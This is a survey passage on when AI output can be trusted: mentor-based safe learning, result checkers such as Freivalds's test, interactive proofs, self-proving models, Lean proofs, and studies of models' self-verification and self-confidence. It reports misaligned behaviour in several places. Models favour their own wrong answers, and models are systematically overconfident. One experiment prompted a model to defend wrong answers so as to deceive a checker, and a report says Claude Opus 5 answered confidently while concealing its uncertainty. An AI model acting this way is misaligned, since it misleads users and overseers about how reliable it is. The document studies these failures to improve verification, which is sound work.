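Some mistakes leave no chance to learn from them. Suppose an agent faces two unmarked doors, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. If it knows nothing that distinguishes them, no method can guarantee a good result. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. A mentor who knows the right door solves it, but abstaining does not if the agent eventually has to choose.

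Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that decides when to defer to a mentor. It assigns probabilities to many possible models of the world and keeps the most probable ones until they add up to, say, 95 percent. It then picks the plan whose worst result across these models is best. If the mentor seems likely to do better than that worst result, the agent lets the mentor act.

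The probability that the agent asks the mentor approaches zero over time, while the agent's performance becomes at least as good as the mentor's. Cohen and Hutter also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause a kind of event that has not happened before. The designers do not have to list the events they fear, but they do have to limit how complex these events can be. If the mentor causes one, the guarantee no longer covers events of that kind.

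The true model of the world must be among those the agent considers, and the calculations are intractable in general. The performance guarantee also has a gap because, as Plaut and colleagues point out, it compares the agent with the mentor from wherever the agent has ended up. An agent behind the wrong door would count as successful, since the mentor could do no better there.

### How often the agent has to ask

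An agent with a perfectly safe mentor can still cause a catastrophe if it asks for help too rarely. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in the worst case, any agent that asks on a share of steps shrinking towards zero becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe over a long enough time.

The proof divides situations into many sections, each with its own safe action, so that advice about one section is useless in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections with two actions each, and the agent takes a million steps but asks only 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong in about half of them. Even if each wrong action has an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all million steps is roughly 1 in 77,000.

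Success becomes possible if the mentor's behaviour follows a rule from a class simple enough to learn, and if advice about one situation is nearly as good in similar ones. Plaut, Zhu and Russell's algorithm gradually learns to predict the mentor's actions. It asks for help when the current situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor recommended the action it is about to take. The rate of questions then approaches zero, and so does the total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor. Their 2024 result covers only avoiding catastrophe. In 2025 Plaut and colleagues extended it to agents that also have to earn rewards and whose actions affect what happens later. They compared agent and mentor from the same starting point, so choosing the wrong door counts as a failure.

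The guaranteed decline in questions is very slow. If ten numbers describe each situation, the 2024 bound on the share of steps on which the agent asks a question falls in proportion to *T* to the power −1/42 over *T* steps, apart from a logarithmic factor. Ignoring that factor, halving the bound takes about four trillion times as many steps. An agent may do better in practice, but it still needs a mentor who knows what to do in unfamiliar situations and a measure of similarity that puts dangerous exceptions far from safe cases.

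## Can single answers be certified when the system cannot be?

Unlike a mentor, who has to know the right action, a checker only has to recognise a right answer. For example, someone who doesn't know how to factor 8,051 can still confirm that 83 and 97 are its factors by multiplying them. For tasks like this, a user can certify single answers even if nobody can certify the system as a whole.

### Checking one output at a time

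Blum and Kannan (1995) developed this idea in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*. Their checker examines a program's output for one input and has to meet two conditions with high probability:

- If the program is right on every input, the checker accepts the output.
- If the output for this input is wrong, the checker rejects it.

If the program is right on this input but wrong on others, the checker is allowed to give either verdict, because some checkers also run the program on related inputs, where its errors can affect the verdict. A project description on Grantome, a database of research grants, contrasts checking with formal verification, which proves that a program is correct on all inputs before anyone runs it. Rice's theorem limits general methods for formal verification, but a checker never has to decide whether the whole program is correct.

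Rūsiņš Freivalds found a simple example in the 1970s. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns takes *n*³ multiplications by the ordinary method, or a billion if *n* is 1,000. Suppose a program outputs a matrix *C* and claims that it is the product of *A* and *B*. The checker works as follows:

1. Toss a coin for each column of *C* to make a random list *r* of *n* zeros and ones.
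2. Multiply *B* by *r*, then multiply *A* by the result.
3. Multiply *C* by *r*.
4. Accept if steps 2 and 3 give the same list of numbers.

If *C* is correct, the lists always match. Suppose instead that the entry in row 5 and column 8 of *C* is wrong, and imagine that the checker tosses the coin for column 8 last. Changing that coin from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two lists in row 5 by the size of the error, so the gap can be zero for at most one of the two results. The test therefore misses the error with probability at most one half.

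If a matrix product contains an error, twenty independent tests all miss it with probability at most 1 in 2²⁰, which is less than one in a million. Each test takes about 3*n*² multiplications for *n* × *n* matrices, so twenty tests take about 60 million when *n* = 1,000, or 6 percent of the work of recomputing the product.

This chance of error comes only from the checker's coin tosses, so the bound holds for every pair of matrices, including pairs unlike any the program has handled before. The program must produce *C* before the coin tosses, because otherwise it could put an error in a column whose coin came up 0, where the check would miss it. The matrices must also contain ordinary numbers, not numbers specified by programs as in Bastounis and colleagues' dosage questions.

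### Proof by questioning

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which a verifier with limited computing power questions an untrusted prover with unlimited power. The method must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of every true claim, and sound, meaning that no prover has more than a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false one.

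Czerner, Esparza and Winslow (2026), in *iSMC*, give an example with two graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. The prover claims that the graphs have different structures, so that no relabelling of the points would turn one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one graph at random, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the structures differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled graph doesn't reveal which one the verifier picked, so the prover can only guess. A false claim has less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving 20 rounds. In Maria Keller's case, the same kind of indistinguishability limits a model, but here it helps the verifier catch a dishonest prover.

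Adi Shamir proved around 1990 that the claims a fast verifier can check in this way are exactly those that a computer can decide with polynomial memory. They include the claim that a ReLU network never produces a certain output within given limits. No general method is known for writing short proofs of such claims. In principle, a user could become almost certain of one by questioning an untrusted machine, though the machine might need an impractically long time to work out its answers.

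Czerner and colleagues built a practical version for model checking, which tests whether a system such as a circuit design meets a specification. Their program turns each logical step of its calculation into a polynomial. For example, "*x* or *y*" becomes *x* + *y* − *xy*, which gives the right result when *x* and *y* are 0 or 1 but is also defined for other numbers. The verifier asks for values at points it picks at random from more than two billion billion possibilities. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so the verifier is very likely to catch a false step.

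In the experiments, the chance of accepting a wrong result never exceeded about one in four million. The verifier took at most 3.6 seconds, while the prover had up to 15 minutes. On average, solving the problems took almost six times as long as it did with an established model checker.

### Models that prove their own answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, train a model to act as the prover. People write the verifier for one task and prove that it is sound. A model is "self-proving" to the degree that it gives correct answers and convinces this verifier of them.

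Their experiment uses the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two given numbers. Suppose the model answers 53 for 212 and 159. It must also supply two whole numbers as a proof, in this case 1 and −1. The verifier confirms that 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53 and that 53 divides both 212 and 159. Any number that divides 212 and 159 also divides this difference, so no common divisor can be larger than 53. The verifier uses no randomness and never accepts a wrong answer.

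Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer, with 6.3 million parameters, on numbers up to 10,000. They compared three ways of teaching it to supply proofs:

- In transcript learning, the model imitates examples of correct answers with proofs that the verifier accepts.
- In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, it produces its own answers and proofs, and training makes the accepted ones more likely. This needs no example proofs, but the model must already succeed some of the time.
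- In annotated transcript learning, the examples also show intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to calculate the divisor and the two numbers in the proof.

They tested the models on 1,000 new pairs of numbers:

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
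| Annotated transcript learning | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The run with verifier feedback took more than a month on one graphics processor, while runs with annotated examples took about 75 minutes each. The annotated examples showed only a limited number of steps, but the models also proved answers for some pairs that need more steps, so they had learned to do more than copy out the algorithm.

The 96 percent success rate is an average over pairs from the same source as the training data, and it could fall to zero on much larger numbers. But the verifier's soundness holds for every input and every model, including one trained to deceive it, so a developer who retrains the model must remeasure only the success rate.

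A user can therefore combine the model and the verifier into a system that abstains whenever the verifier rejects. This system is sound on every input and needs no estimate of the model's confidence, but it may abstain far more often than necessary. After plain transcript learning, the verifier rejected 39.7 percent of answers although only 1.2 percent of all answers were wrong, so about 97 percent of the rejected answers were right.

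Amit and colleagues' method needs a separate model for each task. Developers have since applied similar training, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, to large language models in many fields, though often with checkers that nobody has proved sound.

### Proof assistants

Amit and colleagues point out that models that write proofs in a formal language are also self-proving models. Lean, a widely used proof assistant, provides such a language and a checker. The checker's core, the kernel, is a comparatively small program that tests every step of a proof against fixed rules and axioms.

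In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-found proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a formal version for the proof checker Lean, as Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse*. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximations is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Anyone with the formal proof can check it in Lean without knowing how the AI found it.

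This is compatible with Gödel's theorem because the checker confirms only that a finite series of steps follows the rules, not that its own axioms are consistent. If the axioms were inconsistent, both the conjecture and its negation would have formal proofs, and the kernel would accept both. Users still have to trust the axioms and the kernel, but these stay the same from one proof to the next, and many people have examined them. Programmers have also written independent checkers for Lean proofs, so users can guard against a bug in one checker by running another.

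*Proof-of-work certificates that can be efficiently computed in the cloud* (2018) describes the same division of labour in computer algebra, where one program does a complex calculation and a proof assistant then checks a certificate of the result.

The certificate covers one theorem and provides no guarantee about the AI's next attempt. If the AI searches for a week without finding a proof, the statement may be false, it may be impossible to prove from the axioms, or the search may have needed another day.

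### What a correct check can miss

A proof assistant checks the formal statement, which may differ from what the statement's author meant. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because the result must be a natural number too. Someone who overlooks this convention can write a valid proof of the wrong claim. Readers can reduce this risk by studying the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

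A check may also cover only part of the task. Suppose a model solves *x*² = 4 and answers "*x* = 2". Substituting 2 into the equation confirms that it is a solution but doesn't show that −2 is missing. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a system with separate checks for such omissions. The system broke each problem into parts, solved and checked them, and combined the results. On 20 problems, it got 16, 15 and 13 right in three runs, while the language model alone got all 20 right each time. The checks worked on their test cases, but errors in how the model divided up the problems outweighed the benefit of checking.

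For many questions, nobody has a suitable check. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, exclude creative work, contested judgements and questions whose evidence is unavailable. They also note that confirming what a source contains does not show that the source is correct. The town's records, for example, contained the wrong date for Maria Keller's birth.

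Developers can try to learn a checker from examples when they cannot write one. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives a method that starts with a finite list of candidate checkers and examples of correct reasoning. The method discards every candidate that rejects one of the examples, then accepts new reasoning only if all the remaining candidates accept it. If the list includes a perfect checker, the method never accepts faulty reasoning. El-Yaniv and Wiener's rule for answering questions depends on a similar condition. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of candidates.

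### When people do the checking

People sometimes make mistakes even when they follow a sound procedure. Zhang and colleagues model a person who asks a language model for evidence and checks one detail at a time. Let *q* be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and let *c* be the lowest probability that the person does carry it out correctly. In the worst case, a mistaken check always passes, so a false claim passes with probability at most

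1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

Further checks multiply these probabilities, so a false claim is less likely to be accepted. But a true claim may fail whenever the person makes a mistake. If the model always supplies what the person needs, a true claim is guaranteed only a probability of at least *c*ⁿ of passing *n* checks. The person therefore needs enough checks to catch false claims, but not so many that true ones fail.

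Sometimes no number of checks can reliably both reject incorrect answers and accept correct ones. Suppose a conference schedule violates one of its 100 requirements. An organiser who checks a requirement at random each time, with 90 percent accuracy, needs 332 checks to bring the risk of accepting the schedule below 5 percent. The chance of carrying out all 332 correctly is practically zero, so the method gives no useful guarantee that a correct schedule will pass.

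Zhang and colleagues also compare two ways for a person to check a matrix product with the same total effort, multiplying the matrices directly and running Freivalds's test five times. They assume the person would multiply without a mistake 93.8 percent of the time, which leaves up to a 6.2 percent risk of accepting a wrong product. If the person made no mistakes, the five tests would miss a wrong product at most 1 time in 32, or 3.1 percent. Allowing for mistakes raises this limit to 3.3 percent, and a correct product still passes at least 91 percent of the time.

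The five tests therefore meet the 5 percent target for false acceptances, while direct multiplication does not. But if direct multiplication were half as demanding as Zhang and colleagues assume, it would also meet the target, and would accept more correct products. They chose these reliabilities for illustration, since their experiments used only language models, not human checkers.

### Do models verify answers better than they produce them?

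Developers often use language models to check answers, which is most useful if models recognise right answers more reliably than they produce them, as they often do with facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a fictional disease, to eight models from four families. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it. After further training on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce the old ones much faster than the ability to confirm them.

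Davidson and colleagues found a similar gap in GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026. When they asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it gave the right score half the time. It accepted 80 percent of correct scores and rejected 88 percent of incorrect ones, an average of 84 percent. That average overstates the model's advantage at checking scores, because tossing a coin would get half of the yes-or-no questions right. If the model knew some scores and guessed the rest at random, 84 percent would correspond to knowing 68 percent of them. That is still more than it could produce, and more reasoning did not close the gap.

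A model that recognises a fact may still accept outdated versions of it. After Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with a new one, the models produced only the new answer but often confirmed both.

Verification is less reliable in longer tasks. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten AI agents that solve problems by typing commands into a computer. The agents checked their first complete solutions more than 99 percent of the time but detected only 61 percent of the wrong ones. When a check found an error, it was right 93 percent of the time, but solutions that passed were correct only 52 percent of the time, partly because most first solutions were wrong. Checking was still worthwhile, since further work after the first solution raised the share of correct solutions by about 25 percentage points on average.

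Models also have trouble writing checkers for others to use. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested 19 models on writing programs that check the work of AI agents. GPT-6 Astra did best, scoring 62 out of 100. The checkers rejected 79 to 96 percent of invalid solutions, but accepted only 21 to 70 percent of valid ones. In one group of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's checkers rejected every attempt to fool them, but also 77 percent of the valid solutions.

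A model that checks its own work may repeat the mistake that caused the error. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had produced them. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of the others, with odds between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high. At these ratios, a model that accepted 20 percent of other models' wrong answers would accept between 37 and 68 percent of its own.

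Even a fairly accurate self-check can make answers worse. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and its check is correct 75 percent of the time for both right and wrong answers. The check flags 15 of the 20 wrong answers, but also 20 of the 80 right ones. If the model changes every flagged answer, it spoils 20 and corrects at most 15. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found this pattern in experiments. Most models judged their own answers with 60 to 80 percent accuracy, but self-correction broke more answers than it fixed. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models became much better at checking their own solutions when trained to do so.

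Using a second model as the checker avoids some of these problems, but its reliability depends on the questions. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 question Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers. On difficult science questions, Haiku accepted 67 percent of Sonnet's correct first answers and 15 percent of its wrong ones. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, it accepted 25 percent of the correct answers and 32 percent of the wrong ones. In another experiment, they told Sonnet to defend wrong answers to the science questions. Haiku accepted 6 percent of them, and 9 percent when Sonnet was also told that the checker was a smaller model, though the difference could be due to chance. These figures cover only two ways of deceiving one checker. A different strategy might succeed far more often, whereas Freivalds's bound of one half holds against every strategy.

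## How well do current models judge their own competence?

Much of the work people give to AI systems has no sound checker, so users have to decide how far to rely on the model's own estimate of its chances of success. Researchers test these estimates by asking a model how likely it is to complete a task, then comparing its answers with the results. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues showed that language models can predict, to some extent, which questions they will answer correctly. Recent studies cover longer tasks, mostly in programming, where automatic tests show whether the model succeeded.

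### Overconfidence, discrimination and abstention

Average overconfidence is the model's average predicted chance of success minus its actual success rate. Researchers again measure discrimination with the AUROC, which here is the probability that the model predicted a higher chance of success for a randomly chosen task it completed than for a randomly chosen task it failed.

Suppose two models each complete 50 of 100 tasks. Model A estimates a 50 percent chance of success on every task, so its average overconfidence is zero, but its AUROC is only 0.5. Model B estimates 95 percent on every task it will complete and 90 percent on every task it will fail. It is overconfident by 42.5 percentage points on average, but its AUROC is 1, and a user who noticed the pattern could predict every result.

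The abstention rate also depends on the threshold. If both models abstain whenever their confidence is below 80 percent, A declines every task and B declines none, although only B can tell the tasks apart.

### Predicting success before starting

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than random at discrimination, meaning telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. More capable models were generally no less overconfident and no better at discrimination. In the Claude family, however, overconfidence fell and discrimination tended to rise with general capability, though most Claude models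 still had lower discrimination than several Llama and GPT models.

The researchers turned off hidden reasoning in this experiment, because a model could otherwise have solved the task while it was supposed to be estimating. The results therefore describe quick judgements, and a model with time to think might do better. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, so the findings may not hold for later models.

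### Learning from failure

In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine contracts. A model earned $1 if it accepted a contract and completed the programming task, lost $1 if it accepted and failed, and earned nothing if it declined. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve about half of them. Accepting or declining every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while a perfect judge of its own ability would earn about 50 cents per contract offered.

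Each model had access to the outcomes of its earlier contracts. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profits stayed near zero.

Sonnet 3.5 earned more because it became more selective, although it got no better at telling the tasks apart. Being selective pays even when a model is only weakly able to tell which tasks it can solve. For example, if a model can solve 60 percent of the tasks in the half it is more confident about, it earns an average of 20 cents per contract by accepting only that half.

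All the models still predicted success more than half the time after failing about half of their earlier tasks. This could be reasonable after so few results. Someone who had succeeded at eight of ten tasks, then at four of the next eight, could sensibly estimate a 67 percent chance of success (12 in 18). The larger problem was that the models' initial estimates were too high. Their decisions to accept or decline tasks were roughly rational given their estimates.

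### Estimates during and after a task

Barkan and colleagues asked ten OpenAI and Claude models to estimate their chances of success after every action on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Only four of the models, all from OpenAI, had significantly better discrimination after finishing than after their first action, though the researchers had expected models to judge their chances better as they worked. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident during the tasks. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would complete and slowly on tasks they would fail, so their discrimination improved at first and later fell below its starting level. Models with hidden reasoning did no better than the others.

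Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had one agent try to solve a software problem and a second agent, running on the same model, estimate the chance of success. The second agent could read the files but could not run the code or the tests. The researchers used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set, and asked for estimates before, during and after the work. In one version of the final review, the second agent had to search for bugs before giving an estimate.

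| Model | Actual success | Predicted after ordinary review | AUROC before the work | AUROC after ordinary review | AUROC after bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The models were no better at telling successes from failures after seeing the finished work than before it began. The AUROC was slightly lower for all three, though 100 tasks are too few to rule out chance. In one task, about a dark-mode setting in a web browser, the judging model first gave a 45 percent chance of success because the exact name of the setting would be hard to find. It raised its estimate to 82 percent after reading a solution that looked plausible but failed.

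A model's average overconfidence can be small even when it can barely tell which tasks it will succeed at. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success was 58 percent a quarter of the way through the work, 37 percent at the halfway point and 17 percent at three quarters. At the halfway point it was overconfident by only 10 points, much less than in the final review. But its confidence had fallen about as much on tasks that would succeed as on tasks that would fail, and its AUROC for telling them apart was 0.52, barely better than guessing.

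The bug search lowered the estimates for all three models. For GPT-5.2-Codex, they fell by 12 points on failed solutions and 11 on successful ones, so the search did little more than subtract a constant. Kaddour and colleagues achieved better calibration by applying a standard statistical correction to the ordinary estimates. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and success rate among predictions with similar confidence, was 0.01 after the correction and 0.30 after the bug search. However, such a correction cannot improve discrimination because it keeps the estimates in the same order.

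The bug search lowered Claude's estimates by 16 points on failed solutions and 8 on successful ones, and Gemini's by 18 and 5. These differences could still be due to chance, but in some cases the search clearly found a problem. One failed solution was a one-line change to a library catalogue. An ordinary review put its chance of being right at 85 percent. The bug search revealed that another part of the program would leave out the new information, and the estimate fell to 25 percent.

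Asking several models for their opinion was not a reliable safeguard. In 87 percent of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether a solution would succeed, but only 13 percent of those shared predictions were right.

These gaps may be out of date, because newer models complete more tasks. A model that completes 90 percent of its tasks cannot be overconfident by more than 10 points on average, but it could still be just as poor at identifying the tasks it fails.

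### Large and small models

More recently, *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested three models on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. The models were GLM-5.2, which is among the strongest open-weight models on such tasks, and Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, which are small enough to run on a consumer device. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone. The study did not include the leading closed models.

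| Model | Actual success, easier set | Overconfidence, easier set | Actual success, harder set | Overconfidence, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated their chance of success at 88 percent. In 32 attempts each, GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times and Qwen3.5-9B never succeeded.

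The models predicted less success on the harder set. Qwen3.5-9B's success rate fell by 20 points from the easier set to the harder one, and its average prediction fell by about 17. Subtracting each model's overconfidence on the easier set from its predictions on the harder one would have left them off by only two or three points on average.

Their estimates for individual tasks were less useful. On the easier set, GLM-5.2's average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.21. Forecasting its average success rate of 73 percent for every task would have scored slightly better, about 0.20. Lowering all of GLM-5.2's estimates by 13 points to correct its overconfidence would have brought its score to about 0.19, hardly better than using the average for every task.

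### Training an agent to predict failure

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at each step how likely it was to complete its task. The tasks were household chores in ALFWorld, a text game. The model tried each training task six times, and training rewarded it for stating confidence close to the eventual result, using the Brier score in most versions of the experiment.

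The calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while the agent still completed about 20 percent of its tasks. In a control run that rewarded the agent only for stating its confidence in the right format, the error stayed at about 0.43.

Much of this improvement came from the agent learning that it usually failed. Its average confidence fell from 48 percent to between 8 and 16 percent, and only 6 percent of steps belonged to successful attempts. An agent that always stated 6 percent would have had almost no calibration error, but it would not have discriminated between successful and failed attempts.

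Hathidara therefore compared the agent's confidence with a baseline that used only the step number and rated earlier steps as more promising. Successful attempts made up a fifth of the total but contained only 6 percent of the steps, which implies that failed attempts were about four times as long. A high step number therefore suggested failure. Over complete attempts, this baseline matched or beat every trained version of the agent at discrimination.

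In the first three steps, the step number predicted whether an attempt would succeed no better than guessing. The agents' confidence predicted it with an AUROC of 0.69 before training and between 0.74 and 0.79 after. Among the tenth of these early steps on which the agents were most confident, the share belonging to successful attempts rose with training from 49 percent to between 56 and 66 percent.

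The agent had mainly learned to recognise which tasks it would fail. Before training, when it always chose its most likely output, it put its chance of success at exactly 50 percent at the first step of all 64 tasks in one test. After training, its first estimates ranked the tasks better than chance. It did not become noticeably better at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task, although it improved somewhat at this in TextWorld, another text game.

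### Abstaining on factual questions

Stronger and newer models have been tested on factual questions. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the benchmark whose net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones. The best models at the time scored only slightly above zero. In results from earlier in 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 33. The October 2026 version left out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, but Gemini 4 Carbon still reached 54.

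Carbon's advantage over some earlier models comes mostly from giving fewer wrong answers, not from knowing much more. GPT-5.5 got 57 percent of the earlier version's questions right, and its net score of 20 implies that it got 37 percent wrong. Carbon got about 59 percent of the newer, harder set right and less than 5 percent wrong. When they gave an answer, GPT-5.5 was right about 61 percent of the time and Carbon about 93 percent.

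Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in the October version, at 4 percent. But its net score was not among the top three, which implies it got fewer than half the questions right. In an earlier round, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1 percent.

A model can also change how often it abstains while its discrimination stays much the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, compares the model with Mythos 5 on factual questions without web access. The newer model abstained less, gave more right and more wrong answers, and had a slightly lower net score, within the margin of error. Wrong answers therefore increased by roughly as much as right ones. This would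 happen if the newer model had only lowered its threshold for answering, and so also answered questions on which it had about an even chance of being right.

In July 2026 Anthropic described a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 answered confidently while unsure. If that description is right, the model had information about its uncertainty but did not pass it on to the user. A model could then become more honest about its uncertainty without learning more facts.

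The hallucination rates that developers report can change with the details of a test. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra's rate as 4.2 percent on its launch page, then changed it to 2 percent within about three hours. The figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2 to 9.4 percent. OpenAI described the changes as fixes to give its best estimate of performance. Astra had the lower rate in both versions, but its rate went from about a third of Sol's to about a fifth.

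Progress on factual questions may not carry over to other kinds of judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which biologists worked with Claude Mythos 5.2 (the same model as Fable 5.2, with fewer restrictions). The model was highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it overestimated the novelty of ideas that differed only slightly from existing work. Developers have no list of correct answers for judging an idea's novelty, as they do for factual questions.

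### Does any theorem force these errors?

The diagonal theorems do not explain these results, because the benchmarks contain ordinary software problems, chores and questions, whose outcomes do not depend on the model's predictions. For example, a software test gives the same result whether or not the model predicted it would pass.

No theorem forces a model to be overconfident on average, either. A model with no information about its success rate on a new kind of task may misjudge it, because the same evidence is compatible with a high rate or a low one. Gemini 3 Pro was off by 55 points, an error that feedback could greatly reduce, since 100 marked results are enough to estimate the rate to within about 10 points.

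The errors were mostly overconfident, which lack of information also does not explain. Across all of Kaddour and colleagues' methods, 62 percent of the predictions for failed solutions gave at least a 70 percent chance of success, while only 11 percent of those for successful solutions gave less than a 30 percent chance. Training incentives are a more plausible cause, since ordinary grading rewards guessing and many training methods reward success without penalising false confidence. Hathidara's control run supports this, because the same small model became much better calibrated only when its reward depended on accurate confidence. That result does not show what made larger models overconfident, since their developers trained them differently.

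Poor discrimination is partly unavoidable. Before GLM-5.2 starts the task on which it succeeded 26 times out of 32, nothing distinguishes an attempt that will succeed from one that will fail, so the best possible estimate is about 81 percent for every attempt. This is an indistinguishability argument, and it implies a limit on AUROC. Suppose a model has an 80 percent chance of success on half its tasks and a 20 percent chance on the other half. Even if it estimates each probability correctly, its AUROC will be only 0.8.

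This limit applies only to estimates made before the work. Hathidara's agent chose its first action before stating its confidence, so even its first estimate could draw on a little evidence about the particular attempt. Once a solution is finished, an estimate can also draw on its text, and chance in the agent's later choices no longer limits how accurate the estimate can be. The low AUROCs after review in Kaddour and colleagues' study therefore need another explanation. The judges may have read the code badly, or they may have needed to run it, which the experiment did not allow. Some solutions may also have failed because the tests required something the task description did not specify, in which case reading more carefully would not have helped.

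The newest results on wrong answers to factual questions are consistent with theory, since a model can abstain on facts it has never seen. GPT-5.5 and Carbon got similar shares of questions right, so GPT-5.5's limited knowledge did not make its 37 percent of wrong answers inevitable. Carbon's remaining errors are harder to classify. Some may be popular misconceptions that are as familiar to the model as true facts, while others may be answers that it had good reason to be fairly confident in but that happened to be wrong.

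Users can correct a current model's average overconfidence by grading a sample of its results and adjusting its later estimates accordingly. For the three models in *Blind Spots*, a correction based on one set of terminal tasks would have worked well on another. A new kind of work needs its own graded sample.
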